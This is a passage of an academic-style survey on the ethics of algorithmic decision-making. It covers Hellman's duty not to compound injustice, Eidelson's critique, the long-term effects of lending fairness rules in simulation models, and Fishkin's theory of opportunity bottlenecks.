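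Including the direct effects of a wrong makes the principle much broader. Aliyah, for example, went to an unjustly underfunded school and lacks the skills an employer wants. The employer rejects her for her lack of skills, not for her schooling. Hellman still thinks the employer bears some responsibility for deepening the injustice, because it chooses its hiring criteria and how much weight to give each one.

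Many algorithmic decisions resemble this one. In another of Hellman's examples, Darnell has a low salary because employers discriminated against him. A lender stops relying on income, uses machine learning to look for other predictors, and finds credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may have affected all of these too. Hellman concludes that designers who want to avoid compounding injustice must make this an explicit goal, because a system optimized only for accuracy may find other effects of the same wrong.

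Other considerations can outweigh the principle. Hellman does not think that anyone has to stay with a violent partner because the partner was once abused. In hiring, she concedes, the principle may help only applicants who fall just short. In Amy's case, she thinks it is decisive. Many US legislatures have acted on a similar view. Hellman cites a 2015 article that counted 42 states with laws against at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

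*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) applies the principle to a prominent US health-care algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past health costs as a proxy for future need. Because the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm gave Black patients lower priority at the same level of need, which carried the existing inequality in care forward.

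The spending figures were accurate, but they misdescribed need, which the programmes were meant to address, so this case does not clearly show harm from accurate data. Eidelson treats it as a poor choice of what to predict, and a hospital could correct it by predicting illness instead. If injustice had made some patients sicker, an accurate prediction of illness would bring them more care. But accurate predictions work against victims of injustice when decision-makers respond to disadvantage by withholding something, as lenders and employers usually do.

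### Eidelson's doubts and Hellman's reply

Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a wrong in itself. He thinks Hellman's examples are persuasive because they involve other moral concerns. One is concern for people who are badly off through no fault of their own, which he calls prioritarian regard. Charging Amy a higher premium burdens someone who has already suffered a great deal. An insurer would have the same reason not to charge her more if an illness had left her equally badly off.

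Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, also looks for a simpler explanation. He argues that the intuitions behind Hellman's principle fit better with a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off, perhaps together with a duty not to become implicated in injustice. The first duty still refers to injustice, but it applies whatever the decision-maker's reasons are.

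Another of Eidelson's explanations concerns what an action expresses. An insurer that treats abuse as one more pricing variable can seem to accept the abuse. To show that this attitude matters apart from any added harm, Eidelson imagines a wealthy Black woman who recently immigrated from Africa and has suffered little racial injustice. Someone denies her an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. Eidelson finds this troubling in the same way as Hellman's cases, even though the decision does not add to an earlier wrong against her.

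That concern is weaker when a criterion would be just as useful without the injustice. Suppose a state uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early, and a prisoner scores badly because he was abused as a child. The trait it measures would predict violence even in a world without child abuse, and the state does not care how he acquired it. The state does in some sense use the effects of the abuse against him, but Eidelson thinks this has no moral force. In his view, the state owes the prisoner what it owes anyone who is equally badly off, equally dangerous and equally responsible for his situation.

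This point affects how much of algorithmic decision-making Hellman's principle covers. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that algorithm-assisted decisions rarely conflict with some versions of the duty. A version that covered Amy's insurer but not Aliyah's employer would presumably be one of these.

Hellman agrees that patterned inequality is harmful but denies that it fully explains what is troubling about algorithmic prediction. According to Eidelson, she replies that compounding an injustice is wrong whatever it expresses, and suggests that the two of them may have different intuitions. Her discussion of Aliyah's employer is a better argument than an appeal to intuition. An employer is more than a bystander if it knows its criteria burden victims of injustice and could weigh those criteria differently.

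But the employer would know as much, and could do as much, if a flood had closed Aliyah's school. The argument therefore supports a duty to consider undeserved disadvantage more clearly than it supports a special duty concerning injustice. Hellman is open to extending her principle to undeserved disadvantage that injustice didn't cause. She describes Brett, a prisoner up for parole whose father and brother are in prison, which statistically raises his risk of reoffending. Perhaps nobody wronged Brett, but she does not reject the view that the state should hesitate to hold his family against him.

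### Cases that separate the two accounts

Many real decisions both sustain a pattern and burden individual victims of injustice, so they are little help in choosing between Eidelson's objection and Hellman's. Other cases raise only one of the two objections.

| Case | Sustains patterned inequality | Compounds an injustice |
|---|---|---|
| An employer rejects a Black applicant for poor skills that result from unjust schooling | Yes | Yes |
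| A bank refuses a white man whose business partner defrauded him | No | Yes |
| A prison sets an unnecessary minimum height for guards that excludes women more often than men | Yes | No |
| Employers reject migrants with a recognisable accent whose schools an earthquake destroyed | Yes | No |

The defrauded man comes from a prosperous family and belongs to no disadvantaged group. His debts are real, and the bank correctly predicts that he may not repay. Refusing him has no noticeable effect on any social pattern, so only Hellman's principle, or a general concern for people in trouble, gives the bank a reason to hesitate. Suppose another applicant has identical debts because lightning struck his uninsured warehouse, so that the two men differ only in whether someone wronged them. If the bank could make one exception, it is not obvious that it should choose the fraud victim. Most people would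 probably ask which man needed the loan more, which supports Eidelson's diagnosis.

Intuitions may shift if the decision-maker also committed the original wrong. If a state wrongly imprisons a man and later refuses him a job because of the gap in his employment record, it seems to treat him worse than it would treat someone refused because of a gap caused by illness. But Hellman regards the duty to repair one's own injustices as a separate obligation, so this case does not show that unrelated banks and employers have a similar duty.

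The height requirement comes from *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court recognised a claim of sex discrimination over a minimum height for prison guards. Women's shorter average height is not the result of an injustice, so the rule does not compound one. Hellman acknowledges that not all indirect discrimination does. On Eidelson's account, the rule is still objectionable because it needlessly keeps women out of a mostly male occupation.

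The migrants' poverty also arose without injustice, and at first employers assess them accurately. But if employers begin to treat the accent as a sign of poor skills, young people with the accent may stop training, and the harms in Eidelson's first premise follow. Hellman's principle would apply once employers had wronged some of the migrants, for example by rejecting skilled people because of how they spoke. Eidelson's argument gives employers a reason to act before that happens.

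It is harder to say whether Hellman's account covers structural injustice. She defines an injustice as a harm that results from a wrong done to someone, but she also says that injustice can be systemic. If a lender refused Young's character Sandy because homelessness had ruined her credit record, the narrow definition might not cover her, since no particular person's wrong explains her situation. A broader definition would cover her, but then the lender would need a theory of which social structures are unjust. Eidelson's account avoids that problem by looking only at the present pattern, but it would help Sandy only if her poverty were part of a pattern that follows a visible identity, such as gender. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism*, an inequality matters for Hellman because of its illegitimate origin and for Eidelson because of its severity.

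### Whether equal risk makes people alike

Eidelson and Hellman ask what could be wrong with a decision that treats people with the same predicted outcome alike. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue that such a decision may fail to treat like cases alike.

In one example, a mortgage lender's algorithm predicts defaults accurately. One applicant is a single mother whose career has gaps because she had no affordable childcare. Two others are a couple living in a formerly redlined district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway. A fourth applicant presents the same credit risk but has not suffered comparable injustice. The algorithm treats all four the same. Structural injustice affects both the features the algorithm uses, such as a postcode, and the risk it predicts, but is not one of the algorithm's inputs. As long as the injustice stays stable, the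 predictions remain accurate, so the lender's accuracy checks will not reveal the problem.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that a just procedure must treat like cases alike and different cases differently. The effects of structural injustice on a person are a morally relevant difference, but the algorithm doesn't account for them, so the procedure itself is unjust, in addition to any injustice in its results. They want designers to take these effects into account. They also want people who use predictions to question those predictions and gather more information before forming a belief on uncertain evidence.

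Whether the difference is relevant depends on the purpose of the loan. If the lender only wants to know who will repay, the single mother and the fourth applicant are alike. If a public programme lends money to reverse the effects of redlining, the couple's history is part of the reason for lending. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) takes the opposing view that a procedure does not discriminate if its predictions are equally reliable across demographic groups, and it treats further concerns about selection as matters of distributive justice. The two positions could lead to similar reforms, but they assign blame differently. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would call the lender's procedure unjust, while their opponent could call the procedure fair but the distribution unfair.

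Even if the applicants do differ, it is not clear what the lender should do. Approving the single mother and refusing the fourth applicant gives him grounds to complain, and the loan may leave her with a debt she cannot repay. Help with childcare or a longer repayment period might serve her better. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also hold that only humans are capable of the deliberation needed to resolve the problem. Their example does not establish this, because a lender could ask applicants why their careers have gaps and let a model use the answers. The model's failure to account for those reasons may therefore come from the choice of data.

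### Would the evidence keep its value in a just world?

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) look at why a piece of evidence is predictive. They compare two systems for directing police patrols. One forecasts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras placed evenly across a city and, when someone reports a violent crime, scans nearby footage and sends officers to the scene. If segregation and lack of investment have concentrated violent crime in minority neighbourhoods, both systems send more police there and expose innocent residents to more stops and searches. Loi and colleagues therefore think that Hellman's principle counts against both systems, but the forecast seems to them less fair than the cameras.

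They explain the difference with a test. An assessor identifies the mechanism that connects the evidence to the outcome and asks whether it is part of a structural injustice. If it is, the assessor imagines a similar world without the injustice and asks whether the evidence would still be informative. Camera footage would still show who was at the scene of a crime, but records of past crime would reveal much less about where future crime would occur if segregation and redlining had never concentrated poverty in certain areas.

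The result is the same whether a system forecasts or detects. Crime records from a busy railway station pass the test, because crowds and distraction would attract pickpockets in a just society too. When evidence fails the test, Loi and colleagues recommend more caution about using it to punish or restrict people, but not a complete ban.

They extend the test to a scarce drug that works less well for some patients:

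- A genetic variant that reduces the drug's effect passes, since it would do so in any society.
- Type 2 diabetes also passes. Injustice may have made it more common in some communities, but the drug would still work less well in a patient who had it.
- Unstable housing fails. It predicts poor results only because patients have trouble storing medicine or attending appointments.

In the housing case, the hospital can provide transport or housing assistance so that the drug works as well as it does for others. Loi and colleagues therefore treat a failed test as another reason to use the evidence to provide support, which gives Mayson's preference for supportive responses a more specific rationale. A city, for example, could use the records behind a crime forecast to decide where to put better street lighting.

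The test resembles Eidelson's reasoning about the personality test, which he defended partly because the trait would predict violence even in a world without child abuse. It also gives different results for Hellman's examples. Amy's history presumably fails because it predicts an early death largely due to the danger from her abuser, while Aliyah's lack of skills passes because employers would need skilled workers in a just society too. Someone who relied on this test alone would not object to Aliyah's rejection, however unjust her schooling was.

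Loi and colleagues describe a test that evidence either passes or fails, which is difficult to apply to evidence that would keep only part of its predictive value in a just society. Suppose a record of past burglaries makes a forecast three times as good as guessing, but in a just city would make it only one and a half times as good. Caution about using such evidence should depend on how much of its predictive value would remain.

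Another objection is that nobody can observe the just world. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough and is often available. Eyewitnesses would surely still be useful without segregation, while postcodes would probably not predict creditworthiness. The test is harder to apply to criminal history, one of the most common inputs to risk scores. Loi and colleagues suggest that its link with future crime could well disappear in a society without racial discrimination, whereas Eidelson thinks the link would surely exist without any earlier injustice. A weaker link seems the most plausible outcome, since some people would still be more inclined to offend than others.

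Passing the test does not answer Eidelson's objection either. The cameras still lead to more police stops in the same neighbourhoods and may reinforce the same stereotypes. Loi and colleagues accept that the burden falls unevenly. They claim only that the cameras are less unfair than the forecast, not that they are better overall.

### Who bears the cost

Discounting an accurate prediction usually leaves someone else worse off. In the case of Amy's insurance, the added cost to others can be small. Suppose two in every hundred customers are victims of abuse and each costs 50% more to insure than other customers. Charging everyone the same would raise the other customers' premiums by 1%. People already accept equal treatment despite unequal risk in some settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airports that screen every passenger's bags. If only one insurer charged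 everyone the same, it might lose customers to cheaper rivals, so Hellman suggests that a law binding all insurers may be necessary.

Nobody can spread the burden of missing out on a job in this way. If Aliyah gets the job, another applicant does not, and that person may have disadvantages the employer doesn't know about. Hellman suggests that the principle may help only applicants who fall just short. This limits the employer's loss, but the other applicant still loses the whole job. Eidelson points out that the worst-off people rarely come close enough to qualifying to benefit. An employer concerned only with helping them might do more good by ignoring disparate impact and spending the savings on them.

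When a court gives less weight to a prediction of violence, it puts possible victims at greater risk. If Mayson is right that most crime occurs within racial groups, many of those victims will belong to the communities the court hoped to treat more fairly. The reasons that Hellman and Eidelson give can therefore justify changing an insurance premium without justifying the release of someone who is very likely to commit a serious assault. Supervision or treatment may reduce the danger without keeping the person in prison.

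### What a decision-maker can know

A bank or an employer seldom knows how an applicant came to have a low income or a poor test score. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the more likely a decision is to compound an injustice, the stronger the reason against it. Suppose unjust schooling explains eight in ten low scores in one group and two in ten in another. An employer then has more reason to disregard a low score from the first group.

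But this would treat group membership as evidence that someone is a victim. It would help Eidelson's wealthy immigrant but not a poor applicant from the other group who did go to an unjustly funded school. In the United States, adjusting individual scores by race could also violate the law on disparate treatment. The employer could avoid both problems by asking applicants about their schools, or by giving the test less weight for everyone if it adds little information about who will do the job well.

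Eidelson's account does not require individual histories, because official statistics on income or employment can reveal a pattern, but it does require knowing the future effects of decisions. To find out whether easier mortgages would weaken a racial pattern or leave more families bankrupt, a bank would have to lend to some of the people it now refuses and follow what happens to them and their neighbourhoods. It cannot find this out by checking how accurately its model predicts default.

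## Judging the changes an algorithm sets off over time

When a bank relaxes its lending criteria, some of the extra borrowers repay and improve their credit records, while others default and damage theirs. The next year's applicants therefore differ a little from the previous ones. A social system's trajectory is the course it takes after someone introduces a decision procedure. Unlike the loan applicant's pathway, which covers only her own life, a trajectory covers the whole system, including how many people from her neighbourhood can get a loan twenty years later.

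### How a procedure changes the people it judges

Predictions rely on past patterns continuing, but Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks argue in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* (2022) that using a model can change those patterns.

Decisions change people's prospects, sometimes on purpose. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) gives the examples of a judge who detains a defendant to prevent a new offence and a doctor who treats a patient to prevent complications. If the treatment works, the patient's record will show no complications, and a model trained on such records may underestimate the risk to similar patients who go untreated.

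People also learn from decisions what an institution rewards. Fazelpour and colleagues describe a study of computer science admissions in which researchers trained models to admit men and women at equal rates without seeing an applicant's gender. The models could do this only by relying on features that correlate with gender, such as subfield. This helped applicants in human-computer interaction, which already had a better gender balance, and hurt women in male-dominated subfields. Applicants who understood the rule would have a reason to misreport their interests, and if enough of them did, the rule would stop producing equal rates.

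An algorithm's decisions affect the data it later learns from. A bank, for example, sees repayment only from the people it lent to. In the lending simulation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), methods designed to be fair behaved much like an ordinary learning algorithm and failed to reduce unfairness in the total population.

### The delayed impact of lending rules

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known model of such effects, which describes how one round of lending changes a disadvantaged group's average credit score. In the paper's simulations, repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is 75p − 150(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above two thirds.

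The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it makes money only on borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. A bank that maximises profit therefore refuses some people who would benefit from a loan on average, but does not lend to anyone whose score would fall on average.

Suppose a bank serves a disadvantaged group of 1,000 people and a larger group of 5,000. The bank earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses four on each default.

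| Chance of repaying | Expected change in score | Bank's expected profit per loan | People in the smaller group | People in the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | 200 | 3,500 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 40% | −60 | −2 | 600 | 500 |

The bank chooses the most profitable policy that each rule allows:

| Rule | Loans in the smaller group | Average change in that group's score |
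|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 200 | +10.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 400 | +12 |
| Demographic parity | 700 | −6 |

Under demographic parity, the bank approves 70% of each group, including 300 people in the smaller group who will probably default. Approving a smaller share of both groups would also satisfy parity, but each percentage point cut would lose the bank 25 units of profit in the larger group and save it only 20 units of losses in the smaller one. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that demographic parity can lower a disadvantaged group's average score if the group is a small enough share of the population.

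Equal opportunity does better here, but to approve the same share of future repayers in both groups, the bank turns away more than 900 people in the larger group who have a 90% chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues suggest instead raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible within a fixed limit on lost profit. In this example, the bank could lend to the 200 people with a 70% chance of repaying and achieve the same +12 without refusing anyone it now approves. This would cost it 100 units of profit, compared with about 560 under equal opportunity. The approach works only if the bank can predict both whether borrowers will repay and how a loan will affect them.

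Liu and colleagues also ran their model on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, assuming a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation had similar effects, and neither lowered that average. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that even demographic parity did not lower it. These are calculations of what a bank would do, since no lender in the study followed any of the rules.

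Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the circumstances, so their general results give no reason to prefer one criterion everywhere. Under equal opportunity, a bank may even lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit. But if the bank underestimates that group's scores, it lends too little to begin with, and a rule that pushes it to lend more is more likely to help.

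### What later models added and corrected

Liu and colleagues assume that refusing someone a loan leaves that person's score unchanged on average. Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, drop this assumption and follow the groups over many rounds. In their model, a group's average chance of repaying in the next round is

b × s × r + n × (1 − s)

where s is the share of the group that gets loans, r is the average chance of repaying among those borrowers, and b and n are constants between 0 and 1. If b is 1 and n is 0.4, a group in which 80% get loans and 85% of borrowers repay will average 76% in the next round. If only 20% get loans, with the same repayment rate, the group will average 49%.

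Williams and Kolter found that a lender that maximises its returns from each group separately can make the groups' averages diverge, while common fairness constraints, including demographic parity, bring them to the same level. Much of this apparent reversal of the earlier result comes from the assumption that refusal harms applicants. With these constants, lending raises a group's average whenever the borrower's chance of repaying exceeds n/b, or 40%, instead of two thirds. The threshold in the model of Liu and colleagues would also be 40% if each refusal lowered the applicant's score by 60 points.

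The better assumption depends on what the model is meant to track. Liu and colleagues note that a refused application does lower a real credit score, but only slightly compared with a default. The applicant who needed a loan for a training course may lose far more in future earnings than her credit score would show.

The two papers also reach different conclusions about mistaken estimates. Williams and Kolter show that if a lender misjudges repayment chances by different amounts in each group, even fair policies generally fail to make the groups equal. This result is compatible with the finding that underestimation strengthens the case for fairness criteria, because a rule can improve on profit maximisation and still leave a gap between the groups.

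*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes simulations at Google that extended the original lending model to many rounds. A lender following the equal opportunity criterion widened the gap in credit scores between the groups, but also gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans. Whether the group was better off depends on whether one measures scores or access to credit.

Srinivasan also reports that meeting the criterion every year does not guarantee meeting it overall. Suppose a bank approves 80% of creditworthy applicants from both groups in a good year and 40% in a bad one. If one group has 300 creditworthy applicants in the good year and 100 in the bad year, 280 of its 400 get loans, or 70%. If the other group has 100 in the good year and 300 in the bad year, 200 of its 400 get loans, or 50%.

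People may also stop applying. In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated borrowers who leave after repeated unjust refusals, or after a refusal when they see the lender rejecting their own group more often. Without any fairness rule, the protected group left faster, and by the fifth round only 15% of all applicants remained. Measured unfairness was lower than in a version where nobody could leave, partly because the people the lender had treated badly were no longer in the data. Of the rules they tested, demographic parity produced the largest long-term gap. But the simulation gives the unprotected group a larger automatic improvement in every round, so some of that gap comes from the set-up.

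A gap can even arise between groups that start out identical. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, model a college that always takes the best-qualified applicants and gives equally qualified applicants from two groups the same chance. Attending makes a person's successor in the next generation more likely to be highly qualified. If one group happens to have 120 highly qualified applicants and the other has 80, a college with 100 places admits 60 from the first group and 40 from the second. The admissions are fair, but they carry a random difference between the groups into the next generation.

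Pokharel and colleagues show that such gaps repeatedly appear and fade if no group has any other advantage. But if members of the leading group also get slightly better chances, for instance through contacts, one group's lead can become permanent. A society that has reached equality would therefore still need to watch for new gaps.

All these results come from theory or simulation, and *FairSense* (2025) cautions that a simulation is only as valid as its model of the environment. The results are good evidence that a criterion's effects can reverse depending on the circumstances, but we can't reliably predict from them what effect it would have at a particular bank.

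### Trajectories as objects of moral judgement

Fazelpour and colleagues object to judging an intervention only by whether it reaches an ideal end state, such as equal error rates. Societies keep changing after they reach a target, and people suffer injustices on the way there. The researchers therefore propose judging the trajectory itself, by how it unfolds over time, how robust it is and how people choose to represent it.

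Temporal dynamics concern when benefits and harms occur. Suppose two banks each wrongly refuse 300 creditworthy applicants from a disadvantaged group in the first year and 100 in the tenth. One bank cuts the number to 100 in the second year, while the other stays at 300 until the tenth. The slower bank makes 1,600 more wrongful refusals over the decade. Its delay might be defensible if a quick reform would have collapsed later, but someone who compared only the tenth-year figures would not see the delay.

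A critic could reply that adding up each year's harms captures this difference without treating the trajectory as something separate. Fazelpour and colleagues answer that a trajectory's value also includes what people learn along the way. For example, a clinical trial may expose some patients to harm so that doctors can treat later patients better. This answer is not decisive, because the knowledge is useful for improving later decisions, and a sum over enough years would include the benefits of those decisions.

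Two hypothetical banks each wrongly refuse credit to 100 people a year for ten years. One refuses different people each year, while the other refuses the same 100 every time, perhaps because each refusal weakens their next application. The yearly totals are identical, but the second bank has shut 100 people out of credit for a decade. Adding up harms by person instead of by year could reveal this, but it requires following people over time, which yearly audits don't do.

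A policy is robust if it still works when conditions change. Fazelpour and colleagues describe simulations of a job market in which only some employers adopt demographic parity. Under one version of the rule, the benefit to disadvantaged applicants fell quickly as more employers ignored the rule. Another version held up better but tended to segregate the workforce, with disadvantaged applicants going to the employers that followed the rule and advantaged applicants going to the others. A policy that would be ideal if everyone complied may therefore be a worse choice than a modest one that still works when only some do.

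It is less clear whether a robust policy should take other people's wrongdoing into account. Fazelpour and colleagues imagine an employer filling a customer-facing job in a highly racist society. The better-qualified applicant belongs to a minority, and hostile customers may make her less successful in the job. Ranking her lower for that reason would give in to the racism, but ignoring the hostility would mean misjudging how she is likely to do. They leave the case open and use it to argue that no fairness metric for a single judgement could settle it.

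Representation concerns what people include in their model of a society. An employer that only wants to avoid doing further harm needs to know about its own hiring. One that wants to compensate for unequal schooling also needs to know about applicants' earlier lives and what other institutions are already doing to compensate them. In the lending models, whether refusal is assumed to harm people can change which rule looks best. Fazelpour and colleagues recommend including people with different aims and perspectives, partly so that a policy's supporters don't settle these questions alone.

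An official could use Fazelpour and colleagues' framework to identify the trade-offs that a decision between two policies depends on, but would still have to resolve them. Fazelpour and colleagues say they have no general answer to how much injustice today's applicants should bear for the sake of a more equal society later.

### Elster's case for judging the procedure

The social theorist Jon Elster drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same difficulties. In a 1992 book on local justice, his term for how institutions allocate scarce goods and burdens, he examined cases such as college admissions, military drafts and layoffs. Fazelpour and colleagues recount that he thought it naive to expect anyone to design an allocation scheme that fully accounted for incentives and other side effects.

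In a later book, Elster argued that even people who agree about which outcomes are good often cannot tell which policy will produce them. Worse, someone who already favours a policy can look for a causal model that supports it, then present the policy as the conclusion. He therefore proposed judging the decision procedure instead. A good procedure removes known obstacles to good decisions, such as prejudice and cognitive bias, and people should then "let the chips fall where they may". He allowed that a result might sometimes be bad enough to overturn.

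The lending models give Elster some support. A bank that wanted to justify demographic parity could cite Williams and Kolter, a bank that opposed it could cite Liu and colleagues, and both could describe their chosen model accurately.

Fazelpour and colleagues agree that procedures deserve more attention, but argue that Elster's approach still requires judging outcomes. To overturn a bad result, someone has to notice and evaluate it. Calling a mental shortcut a bias also assumes a standard of good decisions that the shortcut fails to meet, so judgements about outcomes are already part of the procedure.

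Elster's defender can reasonably answer the second point. A loan officer who overestimates default risk after reading about one dramatic bankruptcy has made a factual error, whatever a just distribution of credit would look like. The point about overturning results is harder to answer, although Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that recognising a bad result takes less knowledge than designing a policy to prevent it. In the lending example above, an honest and careful procedure could still apply demographic parity and lower the smaller group's average score by six points. The bank might not have foreseen this, but it could check borrowers' scores a year later and change the rule. Elster's doubts about forecasting are more a reason to make policies easy to monitor and reverse than to ignore their results.

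### Changing what follows from a decision

Most of the lending models change who gets a loan but keep the consequences of default fixed. In *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, Zhang and Hosoi (2024) change those consequences instead, which turns Green's structural response into a mathematical model. Each person has some chance of paying on time, and everyone above a threshold gets a loan. Paying on time raises that chance by k, while paying late lowers it by c × k. People without loans keep the same chance. A loan therefore helps on average only if the borrower's chance of paying on time is above c / (1 + c). This is the same two thirds as before when c is 2, but it drops to a half when c is 1.

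Zhang and Hosoi first ask whether moving the threshold could close the gap between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. They assume that, whatever level one picks, at least as large a share of the advantaged group has a chance of paying on time above it. The threshold that is best for one group is then also best for the other, and at that threshold the advantaged group stays ahead. A different threshold can narrow the gap only by making the advantaged group worse off, without helping the disadvantaged one. (One of their corollaries goes further and states that no threshold can narrow the gap at all. This is too strong, because a low threshold could let in advantaged borrowers who are likely to pay late while still excluding everyone in the other group.)

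Reducing the penalty for default can do more. Suppose the bank in the earlier example approves 70% of each group, as under demographic parity, and the same people default but lose fewer points for it.

| Points lost on default | Average change, smaller group | Average change, larger group | Increase in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 for everyone | −6.0 | +36.8 | 42.8 |
| 75 for everyone | +13.5 | +42.0 | 28.5 |
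| 75 for the smaller group only | +13.5 | +36.8 | 23.3 |

Halving the penalty turns the smaller group's loss into a gain. The gap still grows, because the larger group contains more reliable borrowers, but it grows more slowly.

In their simulations, Zhang and Hosoi compare three policies: changing only the threshold, reducing the penalty for everyone, and reducing it only for the disadvantaged group. They assume that the same resources can reduce the penalty twice as far if the policymaker targets one group. The more weight the policymaker gave to equality, the more often changing only the threshold came out best, because making the advantaged group worse off narrows the gap. Philosophers call the problem with pursuing equality this way the levelling-down objection. A policymaker who cared more about raising both groups' averages often did better by helping only the disadvantaged group,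 since its members had more to gain. The comparison favours the two penalty reductions over changing the threshold because it leaves out what they cost.

Zhang and Hosoi then estimated repayment risk for people who applied for mortgages in Massachusetts in 2021. The applicant data did not show who later paid late, so they trained a model on other mortgages, using four features recorded in both datasets, such as loan amount and debt-to-income ratio. White applicants had lower predicted risk than Black applicants across the whole range. When c was above 1 and the policymaker could reduce it substantially, the best policy was to reduce it for everyone. When c was below 1, the choice of policy hardly mattered, because both groups eventually became almost certain to repay.

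They acknowledge that the model is rough. It counts a single late payment, although lenders are fairly lenient about one late mortgage payment, and it reassesses everyone in every round. It also leaves out people who never applied because they could not afford a home, so it probably understates the racial gap.

How a reform reduces the penalty also matters. If a credit bureau deducted fewer points for a default, later lenders might lose useful information about who is likely to repay. Mortgage forbearance, which lets borrowers postpone payments during a crisis, can prevent some of the underlying damage. Zhang and Hosoi cite evidence that forbearance programmes during the COVID-19 pandemic reduced inequalities and helped families affected by unemployment keep some cash in reserve. They think their model may fit renting better than mortgages, because one missed rent payment is much more likely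 to lead to an eviction filing, and an eviction can damage a tenant's health, job prospects and chances of finding another home.

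## Bottlenecks: decisions that control access to many opportunities

An eviction does the most damage in a city where nearly every landlord checks for past evictions. If only a few landlords checked, the tenant could rent from someone else. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, whose work inspired Green's structural response, built a theory of equal opportunity around requirements like a clean eviction record. He calls them bottlenecks, narrow places that people have to pass through to reach many opportunities. His argument starts from an imaginary society that philosophers have discussed since the 1960s.

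### The warrior society

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) describes this society in *The Idea of Equality*, first published in 1962. Its warriors enjoy great prestige, and their duties require physical strength. They came only from wealthy families until reformers opened the class to anyone who could win a suitable competition. Wealthy families still supply nearly all the warriors, because the poor are undernourished and therefore weaker. The wealthy reply that the competition excludes people for being weak, not for being poor, and that it is just bad luck that the poor are also weak.

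Williams finds this answer feeble, since everyone knows that poverty causes the weakness and that the society could do something about it. In his view, a criterion has to suit the position, but people from every section of society must also have an equal chance of meeting it. He treats a disadvantage that a society could cure as something done to a person rather than a trait of that person. He made the same objection to the eleven-plus, the exam that selected children for English grammar schools, because children from professional homes did much better on it than working-class children.

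In *What is equal opportunity?*, Fishkin (2014) argues that equalising children's upbringing would be only a partial remedy. He suggests free public academies that prepare children for the contest from an early age, and thinks they would help a lot. But parents would still give their children unequal support, and a state that prevented this would violate parents' legitimate freedom to raise their own children. Even if the state raised every child in one institution, some would need glasses or an aide to help them concentrate, so it is unclear what equal treatment would mean.

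In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, the computer scientist Shomik Jain and three colleagues imagine that the academies take in all children at birth and fully equalise their training. The contest would then be fair by Williams's standard. But a child who cannot throw a javelin, and who would have made an excellent scribe or craftsperson, would still have no route to a good life. Neither would a gifted fighter whose skills the contest does not measure. Fishkin's remaining objection is that the society offers only one goal worth pursuing and a single chance to reach it.

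Fishkin added that complaint, although Williams did warn that pursuing equal opportunity without regard to anything else "could lead to a quite inhuman society". Fishkin also gives a modern version, in which a single test at eighteen determines everyone's career. He asks whether shutting out those who fail for life is the best a society can do, even if the test is perfectly fair and they have only themselves to blame for not studying. Unlike Green's argument about the perfect predictor, this objection doesn't require a history of oppression or even a disadvantaged group.

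### Severity and legitimacy

Real bottlenecks take several forms. Many jobs require a degree, many activities require the ability to read, and nearly everything requires money. In *The Anti-Bottleneck Principle in Employment Discrimination Law*, Fishkin (2014) measures the severity of a bottleneck by how strict and how pervasive it is. A requirement is strict if people cannot proceed without meeting it, and less strict if meeting it only helps. It is pervasive if it applies to a large share of the paths to desirable jobs and other roles.

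His main example is the credit check. If one employer among many rejects applicants with poor credit, those applicants can work elsewhere. If most employers do so, the same check becomes a serious obstacle, even though each employer is doing only what the first one did. In 2010 the chair of the EEOC cited survey figures showing that the share of employers using credit checks had risen from 35% to 60% in a decade.

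Fishkin gives no formula for severity, but a calculation can show how its two parts combine. Suppose someone applies to ten employers who decide independently, and each has a 20% chance of hiring an applicant with good credit.

| How the ten employers treat poor credit | Chance of at least one offer |
|---|---|
| None of them considers it | 89% |
| One rejects everyone who has it | 87% |
| Six reject everyone who has it | 59% |
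| All ten halve the applicant's chance | 65% |
| All ten reject everyone who has it | 0% |

A mild preference shared by all ten employers does nearly as much harm here as an absolute bar at six of them. An auditor at any one employer would find the same rule whether or not the other nine used it.

Fishkin also places bottlenecks on a scale from legitimate to arbitrary. A legitimate one serves a good purpose, which in hiring means roughly that it predicts who will do the job well. Three examples differ on both scales:

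| | Severity | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical licence | Strict, but needed for only one profession | High, if it tests skills that patients depend on |
| Credit check for jobs | Pervasive if most employers use it, and strict if they reject everyone with poor credit | Low, if credit says little about how someone works |
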